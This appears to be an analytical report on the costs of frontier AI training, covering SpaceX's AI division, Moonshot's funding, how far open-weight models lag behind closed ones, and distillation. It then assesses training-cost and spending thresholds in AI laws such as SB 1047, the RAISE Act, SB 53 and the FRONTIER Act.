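SpaceXAI carried out the most expensive known final training run, and its parent company can raise very large sums. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the AI division lost $6.36 billion in 2025, four times as much as the year before.

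In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. It rents all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Google then agreed to pay $920 million a month, or about $30 billion in total, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029.

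These are high prices. Google is paying about $11.50 per chip-hour, so each chip would have to be almost six times as fast as an H100 to match the usual $2 per H100-hour. Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour if its deal covered only Colossus 1. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true figure is lower, but Epoch AI still suspects a large premium.

The division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. At the rate agreed in May, Anthropic's rent was half of the third-quarter revenue. Together, the two leases bring in $26 billion a year, more than 50 times the cost of Grok 4's final run. That would cover only about 40% of the division's capital expenditure if it kept spending at its third-quarter rate of $16.44 billion a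 quarter, a figure reported in EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

SpaceX is still developing its own models. In a May stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), it said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI reports plans to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But SpaceX rented out about half the capacity it had at the end of 2025, probably because Anthropic could earn more from those chips than SpaceX could with Grok. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for the amount of computation they used, and the money for a record training run was evidently not enough to win customers.

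Either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take the chips back for a later version of Grok, and Anthropic could leave SpaceX with an expensive empty data center.

### Moonshot follows with far less money

Moonshot, a Beijing company founded in 2023, has far fewer resources than SpaceX. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so Moonshot's whole round would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for about a month. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and usage, was only $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO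 in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

The July valuation was therefore more than 100 times revenue, and investors still wanted to invest more. Moonshot had hoped to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in the July round. By September it was raising money at a $50 billion valuation and had filed confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong. *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (China Money Network, 2026) puts the planned proceeds at $3 billion, while *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) puts them at $5 billion.

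Moonshot hasn't disclosed its computing capacity or the cost of its models, but we can roughly estimate the cost of a final training run. Its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Moonshot made it by giving an earlier model, K3, more post-training. If Moonshot pre-trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost $26 million at 40% utilization, or $46 million at V3's 23%.

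The number of tokens is a guess, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which for K3.1 Pro covered hundreds of subject areas. Even if the true cost were several times higher, Moonshot could easily pay it from its July funding round. Experiments and inference are harder to afford. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity soon after the model's release.

Chips may be a tighter limit than money. Constantin points out that American export controls restrict China's access to chips but not to capital, and Western banks are helping Moonshot with its listing. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

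### How far open-weight models lag

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. To measure how far it was behind closed models, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on a combined index of tests. This was Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed.

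| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024 and the last three models in 2026. OpenAI's spending on computing rose about sevenfold between those years, if its forecast for 2026 was right, but the lag shows no clear upward trend. This is probably the best evidence that bigger budgets at the leading companies don't prevent others from following them. Amazon's result shows that a rich parent company doesn't guarantee a model near the frontier.

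Other measurements make open-weight models look further behind. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open-weight developers may be tuning their models to well-known tests, in which case public tests would understate the lag.

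Kimi K3.1 Pro's results vary in the same way. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on another combined index, by three points. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave AI agents long tasks.

The leaders also improved quickly. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the index Willison had cited, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Changes to the tests in that index could explain part of the difference. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so even an accurately measured lag between releases could understate their lead.

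### Why rising costs should narrow the field

Development is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. OpenAI spent at least $7 billion on development compute in 2025. That equals about 10% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 23 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June. A company with few customers can spend that much only as long as investors fund it.

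Revenue then pays for the next model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue brings further investment. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. The lower price attracts customers but leaves less money from each for research. Others can also sell access to an open-weight model if its license allows.

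The largest developers are also taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of all operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Real growth is unlikely to be that steady, but rental prices have already risen as the two leaders have bought more capacity.

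A newly funded startup would face the same prices. If it raised as much as Moonshot did in July and spent it all on H100s at $2 an hour each, it could rent 200,000 of them for a year, a third of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. It would have nothing left for staff or a second year. That computing would be enough for about seven final runs the size of Grok 4's, but the startup would find it harder to fund the experiments needed to learn how to use such a run well.

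European developers are further behind the frontier. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The total includes only models with a compute estimate, so it may miss some European work. Epoch AI cites the French developer Mistral as a company that has hired researchers from OpenAI despite having relatively little compute.

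### What followers can copy

The cost of matching last year's best model falls quickly, which helps every follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power and argues that a method closes the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

Companies with fewer chips can't rely on inventing better methods to catch up with the leaders. A chip shortage pushes companies like DeepSeek to find savings, but testing new ideas takes a lot of computing, and some ideas save more at larger scales. The leaders also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

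Copying the leaders' methods helps more. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors released their own within months, some using several times less training computation. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders can also copy, especially from companies that publish their weights and methods.

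Distillation, in the loose sense of training on a stronger model's answers, is the one method that clearly favors followers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with these results on a mathematics competition and a hard science exam:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
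| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computation, but not ten times less. Distilled models may do worse outside the tests they were tuned for, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

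In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

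Epoch AI's guess is consistent with both views. If distillation cuts the computing needed by a factor of three to five, it accounts for between half and 70% of a tenfold gap, measured in orders of magnitude. It could then be the largest single contributor and still leave a follower needing two or three times its current computing. But the guess is based on a handful of examples, and neither the official nor the people close to the developers are neutral.

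Distillation also can't put a follower ahead of the model it learns from. Leaders could make distillation harder by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers.

### What a narrow field would mean

Having only a few leading developers matters less to customers if others follow closely. *Interconnects* describes a market in which people pay for the most intelligent model because it can do valuable new tasks, but the price of a task drops sharply once an open-weight model can do it. On this view, the leaders have to keep improving or lose their high prices within months.

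Epoch AI is less confident that followers will keep up. The leaders can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing stayed the same. The leases also make competitors depend on each other. Anthropic trains or serves its models partly on chips that belong to a rival, which can withdraw them with three months' notice.

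Outside researchers depend heavily on companies that release their weights. In a 2024 essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so it needs at least 18 H100s, which cost around $900 a day to rent. A university can afford that for a few weeks. But the weights don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments, and companies can stop releasing them. By April 2026, Meta was reportedly planning a closed release of its next model, although it said it would eventually offer open versions.

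Governments would find it easier to supervise fewer developers. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from three to 56 new models a year near the size of the largest run, and inspecting three is far more practical. But if open-weight developers soon reproduce a dangerous ability, supervising the leaders can only delay its spread, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. The delay would be two to six months by Raschka's measure and eight to ten by the private tests.

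## Training cost as a legal threshold, from California's SB 1047 on

California's SB 1047 would have used training cost to identify the leading AI developers and supervise only them. Developers of the models that cost the most to train would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

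### How SB 1047 defined a covered model

These duties applied to "covered models", defined as models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, according to the bill's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Developers had to make their own reasonable assessment of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

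The bill therefore used the cloud-price cost, even for developers that own their chips. This matters most for Google, which pays far less for its own chips than it would to rent them. Fixing the price at the start of training was also meant to let developers know in advance whether the bill applied, since they needed a safety protocol before training began.

A separate rule covered fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model. The bill also regulated copies fine-tuned with less compute, as "derivatives", but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, which was probably a drafting mistake.

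DLA Piper (2025) notes that the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP matches the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded. An earlier version of SB 1047 covered any model above 10²⁶ FLOP and any model that its developer expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. A later amendment dropped the performance clause and added the $100 million test. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this change severely weakened the bill.

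The dollar test answered the most common criticism of the FLOP test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that as computing gets cheaper, companies far from the frontier will be able to afford 10²⁶ FLOP. A model had to meet both tests, so adding the dollar test could only reduce the number of models the bill covered.

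### What 10²⁶ FLOP costs

At 35% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 80 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, the run costs $160 million, well above the $100 million threshold. It would cost less than $100 million if the price fell below $1.25 an hour or utilization rose above 56%.

| Price per chip-hour | 20% utilization | 35% utilization | 50% utilization |
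|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $140 million | $80 million | $56 million |
| $1.50 | $210 million | $120 million | $84 million |
| $2 | $281 million | $160 million | $112 million |
| $3 | $421 million | $241 million | $168 million |

Two developers could therefore train identical models and face different legal duties. At $1.50 per chip-hour, a developer with 35% utilization would spend $120 million and one with 50% would spend $84 million, so SB 1047 would cover only the first. The cost also depends on the chip and the numerical precision. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $370 million on A100s, at the price and utilization assumed for GPT-4, but $80 million on H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at twice the usual speed. The bill counted 8-bit operations the same as any others.

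The fine-tuning rule was much less sensitive to price. At 35% utilization, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP take 24 million H100-hours, which cost $48 million at $2 an hour. The $10 million test would have made a difference only if an H100 rented for less than about 42 cents an hour.

Here is how the main rule would have treated some well-known models, including ones that came out before or after the bill:

| Model | Computation | Cost at cloud prices | Above both lines? |
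|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $78 million | No |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $191 million | No, only the dollar line |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.6 million | No |
| Kimi K3 (rough estimate) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $26–46 million | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $490 million | Yes |

### How the line moves

At $2 an hour and 35% utilization, $100 million buys about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the FLOP test is stricter. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year, the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP drops below $100 million after about a year and a half, and the dollar test then determines which models the law covers. The effective threshold would reach 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years and 1.3 × 10²⁷ after ten.

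SB 1047 would also have adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation every year from 2026. The adjustment would have been small compared with the improvement in chips. Inflation of 3% a year would raise the $100 million threshold by 16% over five years, while the computing a dollar buys would grow about 4.5-fold.

A rise in chip rental prices, like the one in 2026, can also push a training run over the cost threshold. A 10²⁶ FLOP run at 35% utilization costs $96 million at $1.20 per chip-hour, but $128 million if the price rises by a third. A chip shortage could therefore bring a model under the law without any change to the model.

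The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that, from 2027, a state agency could have changed the FLOP figure but not the dollar figures. The fixed dollar figures would have limited the agency's ability to respond to better algorithms. Even if the agency had lowered the FLOP figure to 10²⁵, the dollar test would still have exempted every model below roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### New York's cost test and its replacement

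New York's legislature passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It kept the two tests of 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million but defined the cost more precisely. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run at average *published* cloud prices in the United States. Large customers often get discounts, so the same run would probably have cost more under New York's definition than under California's, which used "average market prices".

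New York also tried to cover distillation by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. Even with this low threshold, a small change in the price of compute could decide whether a model was covered. If DeepSeek had distilled V3 from a model above both of the main thresholds, V3 would have been a frontier model at $2 per chip-hour but not at $1.50.

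The act applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Anyone who had trained a frontier model without distillation had already spent that much, so this condition affected only companies that distilled other developers' models. Such a company could have spent $50 million distilling a frontier model without being covered by the act.

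Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, with the cost test still in it. She and the legislature had already agreed to replace the test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law, published by the New York State Senate, keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP test but defines a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

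In September 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

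| Law or bill | Computation | Dollar test | What the dollars measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | Training at cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million, or $5 million for distilled models | Final run at published cloud prices | Replaced |
| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for the stricter duties | Yearly revenue | In force |
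| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for the stricter duties | Yearly revenue | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million and $500 million | Yearly revenue | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 billion and $10 billion, plus revenue tests | Development spending over three years | Introduced in July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | – | In force |

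Neither state now uses training cost to decide which developers its law covers. Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, also has a revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU's compute threshold is the lowest, at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $16 million on the assumptions above.

Revenue is easier to check than training cost, because companies calculate it anyway and often have to publish it. But it is a poor measure of what a company is building. A startup could raise several billion dollars and train the most expensive model to date while having no revenue. SB 53 would apply only its lighter duties to that startup, while SB 1047 would have covered it fully.

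The FLOP test now has a larger effect than either dollar test. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so SB 53 probably didn't require a transparency report for them, even though the company's revenue is far above $500 million.

### The case for and against a cost test

The best argument for a cost test is that it reliably spares small developers. A company that can't spend $100 million on a run can't accidentally come under the law. SB 1047's supporters relied on this argument in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which says the vast majority of AI startups would have had few or no new duties. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high FLOP test also spares small developers for a while, because so much computation is expensive. The dollar test keeps exempting them as chips improve.

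SB 1047 based training cost on average market prices for cloud compute, but it didn't specify whether the average should include discounts for long contracts, or which chip's price to use for a mixed cluster. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, and to prefer tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can apply a cost test before training, but outsiders would find the result hard to verify because developers rarely disclose the inputs.

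Even the developer may not know what to count toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computing for synthetic data, work that a developer repeats after a crash, and experimental training that didn't improve the model. Continual learning would make counting harder, because a model that keeps learning while people use it has no clear final training run. If states answered these questions differently, one state's law could cover a model that another's did not.

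A developer could also try to stay under a cost threshold by splitting its training. Suppose it pre-trains a model for $90 million and later spends another $90 million on reinforcement learning. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule wouldn't apply, because the original wasn't a covered model, and the developer could argue that each run should count separately. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act prevent this in their computation thresholds by adding the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. A cost test could do the same, but the original version of the RAISE Act counted only the "final training run".

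The cost of experiments is a larger omission. A company could run a multibillion-dollar research program without any single run crossing $100 million.

Cheap but capable models are the most serious problem for a cost threshold. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Training cost also leaves out the computing a reasoning model does when it answers a question, and that computing affects how well the model performs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger pre-training runs had made AI progress unusually easy to follow, because regulators could track the chips and roughly predict what a run would produce.

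Better algorithms widen this gap every year. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, matching today's 10²⁶ FLOP models would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years. SB 1047's effective threshold would then be almost 700 times that amount.

A threshold that rises with the frontier is reasonable if the main risk is that the newest models will have unprecedented abilities. If the risk is that many people will be able to use a model that helps build a weapon, the law should cover any model with that ability, whatever it cost to train. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

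A law could test for dangerous abilities directly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to require a definition that is based on relevant capabilities and that officials can update. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure the most worrying properties, and that such a test could discourage developers from looking for them. A threshold based on FLOPs or cost doesn't create that disincentive, since a developer can't lower either number by avoiding safety research.

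### Regulating by total research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

Supporters of regulating the company rather than the model compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole company. Some AI risks also come from the company, such as employees who sabotage safety systems or thieves who steal a valuable training method. A law that covers the company can address these risks, and it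 doesn't have to define when a modified model becomes a new one.

The $1 billion line would first cover companies of roughly the same size as SB 1047's threshold. If final runs take 10% to 23% of development compute, a developer that spends $1 billion on development compute spends $100 million to $230 million on final runs. But if a company spends more on research without making its runs larger, only the $1 billion test counts the increase. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on development compute in 2025, about four times the proposed line, excluding researchers' pay.

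One objection is that a company could stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. This reply is convincing, and the revenue tests in California and New York already count affiliates' revenue.

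Accounting is a harder problem. As Z.ai's accounts showed, a company can record its computing as capital expenditure one year and as a research expense the next. Google and Meta would also have to decide how much of their shared data centers to count as AI research.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23, 2026, with support from both parties. It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill would count all spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation over the previous 36 months, however the company accounts for it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

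| Category | Development spending over 36 months | Revenue over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | At least $1 billion | More than $50 million | Risk framework and yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | At least $10 billion | More than $5 billion | Also an assessment by a licensed outside organization |

By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic are very large. MiniMax spent $330 million on development compute from January 2023 to September 2025, about a third of the lower threshold. The definition leaves some questions open. If Larkspur bought its $5 billion cluster and used half of it to serve customers, it would have to decide how much of the price was "attributable" to AI development.

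The FRONTIER Act also combines a spending test with a compute test, applying only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could spend $20 billion on research and still be exempt if it kept every training run below that threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would have to consider improvements in algorithms when setting them, but it couldn't respond by covering smaller runs.

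The bill's prospects are uncertain. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a spending test would miss dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. They suggest a second set of company rules if only a few such developers exist, but admit that this wouldn't work for long if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled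 attacks, partly by using frontier models. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because the most advanced models may pose risks that cheaper ones don't.
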